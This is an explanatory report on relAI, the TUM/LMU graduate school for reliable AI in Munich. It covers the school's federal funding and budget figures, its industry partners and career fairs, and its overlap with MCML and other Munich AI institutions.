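# relAI's industry partners and its place among Munich's AI institutions

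## What relAI is and who pays for it

The Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI) is a graduate school for artificial intelligence in Munich. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) run it jointly, and it takes both master's students and doctoral candidates. The German federal government pays for it through the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), an association of German universities and student bodies that supports international study and research. Funding began in July 2022, and the current grant runs until the end of 2027.

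relAI sits on top of the two universities' normal degrees. A master's student first needs a place on an ordinary course at TUM or LMU, in computer science, mathematics or something close to them. relAI then adds a stipend, a supervisor, extra teaching and a network of contacts. The Bavarian science minister opened the school in July 2023, a year after the grant began, and TUM (2023) presented it then as a complement to existing teaching.

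### The Zuse Schools and the 2022 selection

Three German graduate schools are named after Konrad Zuse, the engineer who built the first fully functional programmable computer in 1941 (DAAD, *Zuse Schools fördern KI-Toptalente*, 2022). They belong to one programme, which the federal research ministry (BMBF until 2025, now BMFTR) finances as part of the national AI strategy. The programme aims to bring AI specialists to Germany and keep them there. Under the DAAD's call for applications (*Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence 2022-2027*, 2021), at least half of the people a school funds should come from abroad.

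The call defines a Zuse School as an umbrella for researchers from several universities and institutes and people from company research departments, all of whom are called fellows. Unusually, a school can support the same student with a scholarship from the start of a master's degree and later with a paid doctoral job, with mentors from universities and companies along the way.

The DAAD ran the selection in two rounds. Consortia had to submit a project outline by 22 October 2021, and the DAAD planned to invite five to seven of them to write a full application by 15 March 2022 and present it in person. The selection committee was to include members from universities, other research bodies such as the Max Planck Society, and the Stifterverband, which would represent companies. Its criteria were fit with the programme's goals, the quality of the concept, whether cooperation across several sites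 was feasible, and what would remain once the grant ended. Applicants also had to explain how their school would differ from existing graduate training in Germany.

Kooperation International's *More international AI specialists for Germany*, a notice on an information portal about research cooperation, gives the count: 18 expressions of interest, six full proposals, three schools. So about one consortium in six got through. The winners, which the DAAD announced in May 2022, were:

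- ELIZA, which TU Darmstadt leads and which concentrates on machine learning;
- SECAI, a project of TU Dresden and Leipzig University that combines new AI methods with microelectronics and has a strong interest in medicine;
- relAI, with TUM in the lead.

TUM also takes part in ELIZA. The DAAD's *More talented AI specialists for Germany* lists the institutions that made up the Munich consortium: TUM, LMU, two Fraunhofer institutes (one for security, one for cognitive systems) and the research centre Helmholtz Munich. Companies were cooperation partners and are not on the list.

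### What relAI means by "reliable"

relAI divides reliability into four themes, and the DAAD's *Zuse School relAI* has a one-line definition of each. Safety means that an AI system should cause no harm or danger. The Munich Data Science Institute (MDSI), the TUM institute that houses relAI's office, offers the example of a robot that must not endanger life. Security means that the system can withstand attacks and leaks: a car's camera should still read a stop sign correctly after a vandal has put stickers on it. Privacy is the confidentiality of data. A model that learned from hospital records, for instance, should not let an outsider work out who the patients were. Responsibility means building social norms and ethical principles into the system, so that a program for ranking job applicants does not mark women down for being women.

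Roughly, a safety failure can happen without anyone intending harm, while a security failure requires an attacker. The two can overlap in practice, since the stickers on the stop sign endanger the people in the car.

Accuracy is not one of the four, which is a little odd, because most people would call a machine reliable if it gets things right. The question of how to ensure that algorithms reach correct decisions because they have learned the right thing does appear in *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022), LMU's announcement of the school, and seems to belong to the school's mathematical research. The definition is wide enough that much careful work in machine learning could pass as research on safety, security, privacy or responsibility, so the label alone is little evidence of how far a given paper departs from what Munich's researchers would have done anyway.

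### Research areas

relAI started with four research areas. One is the mathematical and algorithmic foundations of reliable AI, and the other three are fields of application: medicine and healthcare, robotics and interacting systems, and algorithmic decision-making. The themes cut across the areas. A doctoral candidate in medicine might work on privacy, and one in robotics on safety.

A fifth area, Learning and Instruction, is newer. Enkelejda Kasneci, who directs TUM's centre for educational technology, introduced it at relAI's annual symposium on 24 November 2025. It covers tutoring systems, digital learning assistants and feedback that adapts to the learner, according to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies' *relAI Symposium 2025* (2025). It is hard to tell how far the area has developed. The DAAD's undated online overview, *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*,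 lists it as still in preparation. But relAI and the TUM Center for Educational Technologies hosted an international symposium on future learning on 8 June 2026, so there has been at least some activity in the area.

### Who runs the school

The founding directors are Stephan Günnemann, professor of data analytics and machine learning at TUM, and Gitta Kutyniok, who holds LMU's chair for the mathematical foundations of artificial intelligence. In 2022 LMU called Günnemann the spokesperson and Kutyniok the co-spokesperson, which matches TUM's role as lead university on the grant. Günnemann was also executive director of MDSI when the school opened, and he told the DAAD that the institute helped set up relAI before the school had its own team.

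The fellows, who rank below the directors, are established researchers who supervise the students. The founding members elected the school's boards at their first assembly, soon after the grant began. The DAAD's *Information for fellows from science and industry* (2021) lists fellows' duties as choosing research topics, developing the curriculum, advising on theses, offering internships and looking out for exceptional students. The DAAD's profile of relAI counts 33 academic fellows, but that number is old. The Munich Data Science Institute's *Coordinator of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, a job advertisement with a deadline in June 2026, mentions more than 50 professors who supervise students.

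According to the same advertisement, the coordinator in the office at MDSI organises career fairs, retreats and courses, recruits candidates, looks after the academic and industrial partners, monitors the budget with TUM's central administration, and reports to the directors and the DAAD.

### Three kinds of student

Master's students on scholarships get a stipend and one-to-one supervision from a fellow. According to the DAAD's *Context and programme objectives*, the basic stipend is currently up to 992 euros a month for up to two years, which comes to at most 23,808 euros. Tuition is free, and students get extra money for travel and, where applicable, for partners and children.

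Funded PhD candidates hold three-year jobs paid at group E13 of TV-L, the public-sector pay scale of the German states. The call allows a doctoral scholarship instead of a job only in exceptional cases. A team of fellows and outside partners supervises the candidates, who can mentor master's students. Master's students who do excellent work can move directly into one of these PhD positions.

Associated PhD candidates follow the same curriculum and receive travel grants, but their salary comes from elsewhere. To qualify, a candidate needs a research topic that suits relAI and a supervisor who is already a fellow and has outside funding. The 2021 call allowed a similar arrangement, in which schools could take in as many other students and doctoral candidates as they paid for. relAI's membership, which MDSI put at more than 100 in 2026, therefore includes people who are not paid from the Zuse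 grant.

Besides writing a thesis, students learn to explain their research to others and train other soft skills. The curriculum also includes internships at companies and time in other countries, as well as lectures and seminars, which doctoral candidates may skip.

### Where the money comes from and how much there is

The ministry gives the money to the DAAD, which awards a grant to one lead university per school. For relAI, that is TUM. The lead university may transfer part of the grant to German partner institutions, which is how money can reach LMU. The call sets no fixed shares.

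The DAAD finances the approved activities in full, so the universities do not have to match the grant. The grant covers staff, doctoral salaries, scholarships, travel, events, publicity and fees for fellows who do extra teaching. It does not cover basic equipment, since the DAAD expects the universities to provide offices and laboratories. It also does not cover mainframe time. According to the DAAD's overview, relAI researchers use the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, presumably with other funding.

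Most of the grant probably pays employees rather than students on stipends. In 2023 Kutyniok said that relAI could offer 15 master's places and ten doctoral positions a year. If two years' intake of master's students, 30 in all, received stipends at once, they would cost at most about 357,000 euros a year at today's rate. That is about 12 percent of the grant in a year when it is 3 million euros, and the rest is left for doctoral salaries, the office and other costs.

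LMU puts the Munich school's funding at 13.8 million euros up to 2027. This is exactly the sum of the yearly maximums in the DAAD's call: 600,000 euros in 2022, 1.7 million in 2023, 2.5 million in 2024 and 3 million in each of the next three years. It also fits the DAAD's statement that each school would receive up to 3 million euros a year "in the medium term".

The funding reported for the individual schools exceeds the DAAD's total for the programme. *Konrad Zuse Schools for AI talent made in Germany*, published by the DAAD when it opened the competition in 2021, gave a total of some 25 million euros. When the DAAD announced the winners a year later, it gave 24 million "over the coming years". Three schools at 13.8 million each would need 41.4 million. TU Dresden (2022) reported 13.2 million euros for SECAI from mid-2022 to the end of 2027, which together with relAI's 13.8 million makes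 27 million, without counting ELIZA, the third school.

The gap might exist because the 24 million euros was only a first instalment. The DAAD's article of October 2022 says the ministry is providing that sum "zunächst", meaning initially or for now. The maximum grants for 2022 to 2025 are consistent with this, since they add up to 7.8 million euros per school, or 23.4 million for three. But in December 2025 the federal government put the programme at about 25 million euros for the whole period from 2021 to 2027, in an answer to opposition members that appears in the Bundestag's *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (2025). An even split would give each school about 8.3 million. Either the ministry repeated its original budget line without later additions, or the schools are getting much less than the universities announced.

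No source reconciles these figures. There is some reason to trust the universities, because TU Dresden's figure is close to the maximum but not equal to it, which makes it look like the budget of an actual award. But the government is the one paying, and its figure is the most recent. The 13.8 million is best treated as the amount LMU said the school would get. Neither university's announcement shows how much TUM has received or spent so far.

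### After 2027

Under the call, funding must end by 31 December 2027. The DAAD is also to evaluate whether the model could last, and every applicant had to submit a plan for keeping its school going. In the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (August 2024), the government still described the programme as setting up "initially" three schools, which left room for more.

As of December 2026, no decision on funding after 2027 seems to be public. MDSI's job advertisement lists the application for continuation after 2027 among the coordinator's tasks, so the application was still unfinished in mid-2026. The post runs only to 31 December 2027, with an extension if the funding continues. The government's answer of December 2025 gives no figure for the Zuse Schools beyond 2027, although the same passage lists a budget for another AI programme, the Humboldt professorships,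 up to 2031. The missing figure is only weak evidence about later funding, since the government declined in the same document to discuss decisions it had not yet taken.

Some of relAI's commitments already extend beyond its current grant. relAI set 13 January 2026 as the closing date for its 2025/2026 round of PhD applications, with jobs starting on 1 April 2026 or later that year. A three-year contract starting that April would end in March 2029, fifteen months after the grant does, and the salaries for those months would need further funding.

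## How companies take part in relAI

The federal grant allows relAI to run without money from companies. Companies can contribute mostly their employees' time. They can advise on a thesis, take on an intern, host an afternoon of talks or send recruiters to a career fair. The DAAD's profile of the school lists 17 "industry partners".

### Who the partners are

Thirteen of the 17 are companies:

| Sector | Companies |
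|---|---|
| Cars and car parts | BMW, VW, Bosch, Denso |
| Insurance | Allianz, Munich Re |
| Medical technology | Siemens Healthineers, ImFusion |
| Software and internet | Google, Celonis |
| Other industry | Siemens, Infineon (chips), Linde (industrial gases) |

About half of the companies have their headquarters in or near Munich. Their industries fit relAI's fields of application fairly well. The medical firms have an obvious interest in the research on healthcare, and the car makers in the research on robotics. Insurers decide whom to cover and at what price, which is the kind of decision relAI means by algorithmic decision-making.

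Three of the other four are institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's big organisation for applied research: AISEC (security), IKS (cognitive systems) and IIS (integrated circuits). AISEC and IKS also belonged to the consortium that won the grant, so they are closer to founders than to outside partners. The fourth, UnternehmerTUM, is TUM's centre for start-ups.

The list is undated, but it probably records the early partners. It shares a page with an interview that Günnemann gave soon after the grant began, and it leaves out the software company SAP, which now works with relAI. Someone has edited the page since July 2023, though, as it gives relAI's account on X, a name Twitter adopted that month. In May 2022 LMU reported more than 20 partners from research and industry together. The DAAD's page names 31, 14 of them academic, so either the network grew a little after the launch or LMU's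 count was rough.

### Theses, supervision and internships

Master's students at relAI can choose to write their final thesis with an industry partner. The DAAD does not say who picks the topic, whether the company pays the student or who owns the results. The student probably gets a real problem to work on, perhaps with data that no university has, and the company probably gets months of work on it and time to assess a possible recruit.

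Each doctoral candidate's supervision team includes "external partners", who advise on technical aspects of the thesis and on personal development. The term is broader than "company" and could presumably include a Fraunhofer researcher, so joining the programme does not guarantee a supervisor from industry.

It is also unclear how formal the companies' role as mentors is. In the DAAD's call, company researchers were to be fellows and mentors, like the academics. The DAAD's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in its 2026/27 list of international programmes, promises doctoral candidates "close mentoring by fellows from academia and industry". But the DAAD's profile of relAI counts only academic fellows and describes company people as outside partners. Neither the entry nor the profile names a fellow from a company.

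Under the call, fees for fellows' extra teaching generally cannot go to employees of the university that holds the grant. A company researcher who taught a relAI course could therefore receive money from the school, although one might expect money in an industry partnership to go the other way. Public sources don't show whether relAI has ever paid such a fee.

It is unclear whether doctoral candidates must do an internship. The DAAD groups internships with stays abroad in one part of the curriculum and, unlike the lectures and seminars, does not mark that part as optional for them. Internships may therefore be compulsory, but a research visit to a foreign university may be enough to meet the same requirement. According to the programme entry for 2026/27, doctoral candidates earn the relAI certificate by collecting course credits, "gain[ing] relevant expertise" and taking part in relAI's activities.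 Some components are mandatory and others elective, but the entry does not make clear which category internships fall into.

The DAAD does not say how long the internships last or who signs the contract. Its *Handreichung zur wirkungsorientierten Projektplanung und zum Monitoring* (2021), a guide for applicants on setting measurable targets, mentions a four-week internship, but only in a made-up example at a company called "XYZ". Funded doctoral candidates already have a job at a university, so they would presumably need leave or a separate agreement to work at a company for any length of time.

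### SAP as an example

SAP, a business software company, is the partner whose involvement with relAI is easiest to follow. Its undated announcement of the cooperation, on a TUM website, describes two kinds of event. In a series of industry workshops, relAI's students presented their research to the school's partners, including SAP employees. At a separate networking event, SAP, BMW, Infineon and the medical-imaging software company ImFusion presented their own work on reliable AI, and students could talk to their staff in smaller groups. SAP said it wanted to connect academic research with practical use, but it did not announce any funding, internships or joint research projects.

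relAI and MDSI also give pitch talks at SAP, which are short research talks for the company's staff with informal discussion afterwards. SAP (2026) invited people to one such event on 22 September 2026 at its campus in Garching, the town where MDSI has its office. The talks were to last an hour and a half. The invitation names three speakers from TUM, two of them with a link to relAI:

- Annika Schneider works on how to evaluate models that give probabilities instead of flat answers. A model can do well on the usual measures and still lead its users to bad decisions, so she looks at how well it serves the decisions that people base on it.
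- Sameer Ambekar works on distribution shift, the problem that a model in use meets data unlike anything in its training. (A hospital might buy a new scanner, for instance, whose images look slightly different.) His argument is that models that do extra computation at the time of use, by adapting or by reasoning, cope with unfamiliar data more reliably than models that rely only on what they learned in training.

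The third speaker, Bhavatarini Kumaravel, came from the MDSI side, with a talk on using reinforcement learning to design structures that need less material. SAP put "relAI Fellow" under Schneider's and Ambekar's names, but the title seems to belong to the professors they work for, since Ambekar was going to talk about his own doctoral research.

An undated MDSI report describes another afternoon of talks at SAP, probably an earlier one. Of the four speakers, MDSI identifies only Max Beier as a relAI student. He presented a way of describing complicated changing systems with linear mathematics, which makes them easier to forecast and control. Parastoo Pashmchi, an industrial PhD student at SAP, presented a method for filling gaps in data. It draws each missing value from the values in similar records, so that the completed data keep their original spread and users can see how uncertain the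 filled-in values are. SAP can use this in forecasting green energy, where records of solar production are often incomplete. The other two talks were about a protein database and a national research infrastructure for computing.

This requires little of either side compared with other industry cooperation. Students get practice explaining their work to people outside their group, and SAP's staff hear about research at a nearby university. MDSI says the guests also explored possible collaborations, but it does not report that any came about.

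SAP's more substantial ties to TUM are outside relAI. The protein database ProteomicsDB came out of a collaboration between SAP and the TUM professor Bernhard Küster in 2012, ten years before relAI existed, and it still runs on SAP's database software. On 1 December 2026 TUM (2026) announced that SAP had become a "Platinum Partner" of TUM Venture Labs, which supports start-ups. The focus there is on defence, AI and quantum software. So when SAP hires a TUM graduate or takes up an idea from the university, relAI is only one of several possible sources of the contact.

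### Career fairs and the symposium

On 23 October 2025 relAI co-organised the first Munich Career Fair AI & Data Science with MDSI, the AI-Hub@LMU (LMU's platform for AI) and the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a much larger research centre of the two universities. At the three-hour fair, each company gave a short talk about its work in AI, and students could then speak to its staff.

According to TUM, 500 people applied to attend the career fair and more than 160 took part. Tickets were free, and the organisers gave preference to their own students. TUM counts 12 industry partners, while MCML's *Munich Career Fair AI & Data Science 2025* (2025) lists 11. The registration page (MCML, AI-Hub@LMU, relAI and MDSI, 2025) also lists 11: Celonis, Denso, Diehl, GE Healthcare, Google, ImFusion, Munich Re, QuantCo, SAP, Thyssenkrupp and Zeiss. A twelfth may have signed up late.

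Only five of those eleven are on the DAAD's list of relAI partners, and eight companies on that list, including BMW, Siemens and Allianz, were not on the registration page. The differences could be because the list is old, or because some of the exhibitors came through the other organisers. Either way, a company does not need to be a relAI partner to recruit relAI's students, and not all partners take the opportunity to do so.

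A second joint fair in 2026 had 14 industry partners, according to a notice of 4 November 2026 that appears alongside MCML's *Munich Career Fair for AI & Data Science 2025* (2025). MCML (2026) held a separate fair for its own community in June, with SAP, DeepL, NVIDIA and Allianz. The organisers have reported how many companies came to the two joint fairs, but not how many students found a job or an internship there.

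People from companies also speak at relAI's annual symposium. The November 2025 symposium was at the Haus der Bayerischen Wirtschaft, a Munich venue for business associations. The panel included Anna Kopp, who is responsible for Microsoft's internal IT in Germany, and Maria Sievert, the founder of the start-up inveox. Neither company is on the DAAD's list. According to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, Kopp, Sievert and two academics discussed how to balance innovation, safety and scale, and what governance and certification should look like. relAI's students showed posters of their research at the end of the symposium. Industry representatives also attend the annual network meeting that the three Zuse Schools hold together.

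### How deep the ties go

In his early interview with the DAAD, Günnemann said he wanted master's students to meet companies early, because many of them do not know how much one can do with AI. He also said that relAI planned "in the medium term" to work closely with industrial partners so that companies could try out the methods the school developed.

relAI and its industry partners have clearly been in contact, but more than four years after the grant began, there is much less evidence that companies have tried relAI's methods. In their accounts of the partnership, the DAAD, SAP, TUM and MDSI do not name any company that has tested a relAI method or any student who has done an internship with a partner. They also mention no joint paper with a company and no payment from one. BMW has publicly praised the Zuse Schools for training experts, but did not mention any project of its own. Collaboration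 with relAI's academic partners is better documented. The DAAD quotes Juan Carlos Perdomo, a computer scientist at New York University, on a prize-winning paper that he wrote with a visiting researcher from relAI.

This silence is only moderate evidence that the deeper cooperation is missing. Companies rarely announce ordinary internships, and a company that tests a new method on its own products has good reasons to keep quiet about it. Joint papers, however, normally list the authors' employers, so anyone could count them by going through the publications of relAI's students, but no such count seems to be public.

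The DAAD probably knows more than it has published. Its monitoring guide requires every Zuse School to report each year on the support it offers students, such as supervision of internships and of theses in companies, and on how many students took part. The schools must also state how many of their fellows come from business and how many new business contacts they have made. However, they report all money from outside the DAAD as a single sum, so public research grants can't be distinguished from company funding, and they are not asked about trials in companies. The DAAD's online presentation of the programme gives a figure for internships in Germany, but only for all three schools combined.

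### Whether companies can influence the research

Suppose a doctoral candidate studies how driver-assistance systems fail, and a car maker's engineer helps supervise the work. The engineer knows things about cars that no professor does, but the car maker might prefer that certain failures not be published. Because relAI specialises in reliability, it has more reason than most schools to consider this risk.

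On paper, companies have a say in relAI's research topics. The DAAD's list of fellows' duties, which starts with choosing research topics, applies to fellows from industry as well as science. Fellows were also supposed to align their activities with promising solutions for both business and academia. The DAAD's selection committee was to judge applicants partly on whether they had brought in people from company research departments, and an advisory board for the programme was to include company representatives. If relAI's research leans towards what industry finds useful, that is at least partly what the government asked for.

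Public money pays the salaries of relAI's funded doctoral candidates, so a company that dislikes a result cannot stop their pay. Associated candidates are a possible exception, because their supervisors need third-party funding, which at German universities includes company contracts as well as public research grants. A company could in principle finance a doctorate inside relAI this way, and it would then have much more influence over the topic. There is no public record of this happening.

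Günnemann, who once worked in a company's research department, presented industry's influence as an advantage. He told the DAAD that cooperation with companies is particularly productive because they know the real-life problems. That is a fair point, but it does not address the worry about unwelcome results, which the interviewer did not raise. relAI does not seem to have published a policy on such results. The DAAD's selection criteria included "sound agreements" between universities and companies, and these agreements usually settle who owns the results and whether a company may delay publication. relAI's agreements would be more informative, but they are apparently not public.

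The talks at SAP give a little evidence about the topics. Those with a link to relAI were about uncertainty, unfamiliar data and changing systems, which are standard problems in academic machine learning. The one talk with a clear SAP application came from SAP's own doctoral student. But three talks are a tiny sample, and they do not show how the subjects were chosen. Companies could also influence topics without a clause in a contract. A student who hopes to work at BMW, for example, may pick a topic the company would like without being asked.

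## relAI among Munich's AI institutions

relAI is a small school in a city with many AI organisations, and it shares professors, students and events with several of them. The most similar is MCML, the larger research centre of the same two universities.

### relAI and MCML

MCML is mainly a research centre, though it also trains doctoral students, while relAI is mainly a training programme. Wikipedia's *Munich Center for Machine Learning* dates MCML's founding to 2018, four years before relAI's grant began. According to MCML's *A top spot for AI and ML research in Europe*, the federal government and Bavaria fund it permanently as one of six national AI competence centres, so it has no funding deadline like relAI's at the end of 2027.

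A doctoral student might notice little of this difference. In October 2025, TUM (2025) advertised a three-year post at MCML at pay group E13, and relAI offers its funded PhD candidates the same terms.

Figures for MCML's size vary. Wikipedia gives about 600 staff. MCML's *About* page lists more than 70 principal investigators (PIs, the researchers who lead its groups) and associates, plus more than 350 junior members, for a total of at least 420. TUM's advertisement gives 80 PIs. Growth may explain part of the gap, since the *About* page still uses the federal ministry's old name and may be out of date. "Staff" is also probably the wrong word, because many of these people presumably work for the two universities and are members of MCML. relAI has about 100 students, more than a quarter of MCML's number of junior members, although some people are in both counts.

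Its focus on reliability does not set relAI apart very clearly. MCML's *Principal Investigators* lists Zeynep Akata, whose field is "Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning". Franziska Boenisch, who works on privacy and security, joined MCML in December 2026, and MCML also has a research group on the ethics of AI. MCML's researchers thus cover at least three of relAI's four themes.

relAI's clearest distinction is its scholarships for master's students. MCML has a yearly call for doctoral applicants, and even offers school leavers a voluntary year in science and technology. But its overview of opportunities has nothing specifically for master's students, who would have to look among its jobs for student assistants.

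### What MCML offers companies

MCML's services for companies are more developed than relAI's. Its *Industry Partnerships* offers joint research projects, doctoral internships, workshops and pitch talks, and points to a selection of papers that MCML researchers have written with industry. relAI doesn't seem to have such a selection. MCML also has a machine learning consulting unit, but its clients are researchers in applied fields.

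MCML's internship rules are much clearer than relAI's. In its Industry Internship Program, a doctoral student works full-time at a company for three to six months. The student and the company sign the contract directly, and MCML only brings them together and coordinates. The supervisor must endorse the plan, the university must approve it, and the work must fit the student's research and training.

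MCML tells companies that they will get an "opportunity to shape research directions". Such influence could worry people about relAI too, though here the supervisor can refuse. MCML does not say how many students have done an internship.

Some relAI students can probably use this programme. MCML says it is for "its PhD students" but defines eligible students as those enrolled at LMU or TUM, which would cover relAI's doctoral candidates. Those who work in an MCML professor's group have the best claim.

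MCML's pitch talks follow the same format as the ones relAI and MDSI give at SAP. MCML took its researchers to the consultancy Reply in May 2026. In November they visited MTU Aero Engines for talks on AI and physics in aerospace engineering, according to a notice accompanying MCML (2025). Another round was due at the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz on 24 November.

Four companies presented themselves at MCML's own career fair in June 2026. Each had ten minutes, and MCML set aside another 75 minutes for conversation. One of the four was Allianz, a relAI partner that was not on the list for the joint fair in 2025.

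In August 2024, MCML also agreed to work with the appliedAI Initiative, whose main business is advising companies on adopting AI. Feigl (2024), in *AppliedAI and MCML join forces on AI*, explains that a company can bring a question to either organisation. The two then look for a suitable team of appliedAI employees and an MCML chair to join the company's project. Feigl describes how the partnership was meant to work but does not report any completed projects.

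### People who belong to both

No organisation seems to have published a count of relAI fellows who are also MCML members. A partial check is possible with the people whose links to relAI are public, using MCML's *Research Groups* and its announcements:

| Person | Link to relAI | Role at MCML |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan Günnemann | Founding director | Core PI |
| Gitta Kutyniok | Founding director | PI |
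| Julia Schnabel | Fellow | Core PI |
| Stefan Feuerriegel | Fellow | Core PI |
| Claudia Eckert | Fellow | None known |
| Enkelejda Kasneci | Introduced the fifth research area | Core PI |
| Eyke Hüllermeier | Supervises Yusuf Sale | Core PI |
| Bernd Bischl | Supervisor of Hannah Schulz-Kümpel | Director |
| Vincent Fortuin | Supervises Annika Schneider | Collaborating PI |

The TUM Center for Educational Technologies identifies Schnabel, Feuerriegel and Eckert as fellows. Schulz-Kümpel's speaker profile for useR! 2024, a conference on the programming language R, mentions her link to Bischl.

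Four of the five directors and confirmed fellows are in MCML. The last four people in the table are also in MCML, and they are probably fellows too, since relAI's students normally have a fellow as supervisor. That would make eight out of nine. The sample is skewed, though, because well-known professors are more likely to give keynotes and appear on websites. relAI has more than 50 professors, and all that can be established from public records is that at least four of them, and probably at least eight, are also in MCML. The true number could easily be much higher, since MCML has 80 PIs at the same two universities.

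### How one paper counts twice

Christopher Bülte, Yusuf Sale, Kutyniok and Hüllermeier wrote a paper for the 2026 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. It proposes a common framework for measuring the uncertainty of a model's numerical predictions. MCML (2026) includes it among the nine papers its researchers contributed to the conference. It could equally be counted as relAI's work, since Bülte and Sale are relAI doctoral candidates and Kutyniok is one of the school's directors.

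The same thing happens with prizes. When Sale won a young researcher award from the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, MCML's *Yusuf Sale Receives IJAR Young Researcher Award* (2025) described him as an MCML junior member from Hüllermeier's group and did not mention relAI. A relAI announcement could omit MCML and be just as accurate.

Adding MCML's and relAI's publication lists together can count the same paper twice. If MCML reports nine papers at a conference and relAI reports three, all of them by people who belong to both, Munich has produced nine papers, not twelve. Removing the duplicates is easy if both organisations publish titles, but it does not show which of them made the work possible. Sale might have written the same paper without relAI, or without MCML. The acknowledgements are a better guide than the membership lists, since authors usually name whoever paid for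 their time there.

Sometimes more than two institutions are involved. MCML's *News* reports that Fortuin won a European Research Council grant for work on reliable AI with small amounts of data. The University of Technology Nuremberg hosts the project. Fortuin supervises Schneider, a relAI student. If she contributed to the project, a single paper from it could appear in the records of MCML, relAI, Nuremberg and her own institutes.

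### Other institutions around relAI

Schneider is also the best evidence of a working link with Helmholtz Munich, a health research centre that belonged to relAI's founding consortium. In her profile on the website of Fortuin's group, *annika schneider*, she describes herself as a relAI PhD student at Helmholtz Munich and TUM. Julia Schnabel, the relAI fellow who works on medical imaging, also has posts at both.

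AISEC and IKS, the two Fraunhofer institutes in the consortium, are less visible. AISEC's connection to relAI may depend largely on Eckert, a professor of IT security at TUM who has also headed the institute. The public record links no particular student or project to IKS.

AI-Hub@LMU mainly shares events with relAI. It helped with the October 2025 career fair and advertised the relAI symposium a month later. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre provides computing to relAI's researchers, as it does for Munich's universities in general. MCML has a more active public relationship with the centre, and its members went there in May 2026 for pitch talks and a tour.

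TUM takes part in both relAI and ELIZA, the Zuse School for machine learning. When the DAAD asked Günnemann about the overlap, he said that relAI's team worked closely with its Munich colleagues in ELIZA anyway, and that the Zuse Schools had planned joint workshops and fairs from the application phase onwards. He thought their most important joint task was making the schools known abroad. That makes sense for recruitment, but an applicant interested in machine learning at TUM could reasonably wonder which school to choose.

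### What Bavaria pays for

Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, opened relAI in July 2023, although the school's grant comes from the federal government rather than Bavaria. At the opening, he said the state government's 5.5-billion-euro Hightech Agenda had made Bavaria one of the top three AI regions in the world. The TUM announcement includes no source for this ranking.

The Hightech Agenda covers all of science and technology, and only part of the 5.5 billion goes to AI. MCML is one of the recipients, according to its job advertisement *Science Manager for Research Funding Acquisition*. The agenda also created AI professorships across Bavaria. Albrecht's *Advancing Research in AI and Machine Learning* reports that almost a third of the around 60 professors then at MCML were involved in these professorships, which would be just under 20 people.

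Some of this money probably reaches relAI indirectly. Kutyniok holds the Bavarian AI Chair for the Mathematical Foundations of AI, according to an author's note at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Bülte started his doctorate at her chair in March 2024 and became an associated PhD candidate of relAI two months later. The relAI grant does not pay his salary, so the chair may well pay it. Because TUM and LMU are state universities, Bavaria also normally pays their professors, including those who supervise relAI's students.

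The state also supports baiosphere, a network for AI research and business in Bavaria. The DAAD, TUM and LMU do not mention it when they explain who finances relAI. Any connection between baiosphere and relAI is probably limited to contacts and publicity.

Bavaria's most recent AI projects have mostly involved MCML. In April 2026 MCML announced the Bavarian AI Foundation Model Initiative in its *News*. The state science ministry funds the initiative to make Bavaria less dependent on technology from elsewhere. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own tasks. In May the television news programme *Tagesschau* covered what seems to be the same initiative, which includes more than 50 million euros for Nvidia's AI chips, and featured the MCML professor Björn Ommer. MCML also joined a Bavarian business delegation to the San Francisco Bay Area in March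 and hosted federal and state ministry officials in April. relAI has no role in any of these announcements. Its students might benefit from the chips if their supervisors get access, but nobody has publicly promised that.

### Who comes to the relAI symposium

relAI does have an event of its own that attracts people from government and business. LMU's *relAI Symposium 2025 on Generative AI* described the aim of the half-day meeting as exchange between science, politics and industry. Rolf-Dieter Jungk, a state secretary at the federal research ministry, gave a welcome address by video. The presidents of TUM and LMU also spoke.

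Most of the speakers, however, were academics. LMU's published programme highlights list thirteen people, apart from the students. Jungk was the only one from government. Anna Kopp of Microsoft was the only one from an established company, and Maria Sievert, the founder of inveox, also ran the healthcare branch of TUM Venture Labs. The other ten came from universities or from acatech, the national academy of engineering, whose president is Eckert. Nobody from the Bavarian government is on the list, but Blume joined a panel at MCML's first Munich AI Day in 2024.

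As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public announcement or report of a 2026 edition. The June 2026 symposium on learning was a separate event. Its panel on responsible AI in European education included Daniele Esposito of Google for Education and Andrea Martin of IBM, according to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies. Of the two companies, only Google is on relAI's partner list.

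### Duplication or reach

Some of the work of Munich's AI organisations overlaps. relAI and MCML both take researchers to companies for short talks, support stays abroad and train doctoral students, often under the same professors. MCML ran a career fair in June 2026 and helped relAI and MDSI with another that autumn. Each organisation needs its own office and some of the same professors' time.

The argument for the present arrangement is that relAI could not provide much of this alone. With about 100 students, it would struggle to attract 14 companies to its own career fair, and it has no supercomputer. Sharing these resources lets it spend its grant on people. The joint fair, for example, replaced what might have been three separate events.

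Which view is more convincing depends on the student. An associated PhD candidate in an MCML professor's group already has a salary and a supervisor, and probably has access to MCML's internships and pitch talks. relAI adds a curriculum, travel money and a network of people working on related problems. These may be useful, but MCML could probably provide most of them at little extra cost. Funded doctoral candidates get more from relAI because it pays their salaries, although another programme could have created similar jobs with the same money.

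The argument that relAI duplicates MCML is weakest for master's students. relAI offers someone who arrives from abroad with a bachelor's degree a stipend, a professor and a possible route to a doctorate, and MCML does not seem to offer an equivalent. If the federal grant ended and MCML took over relAI's other activities, the master's scholarships would be the hardest part to replace.

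## What relAI has added to research and to the supply of AI specialists

relAI's best-known research result is about unemployment offices. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, a relAI student, wrote the paper with Christoph Kern of LMU and Juan Carlos Perdomo, who was at Harvard at the time. In July 2025 it won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. Only six papers received the award that year, according to MCML (2025).

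### Better predictions or more caseworkers

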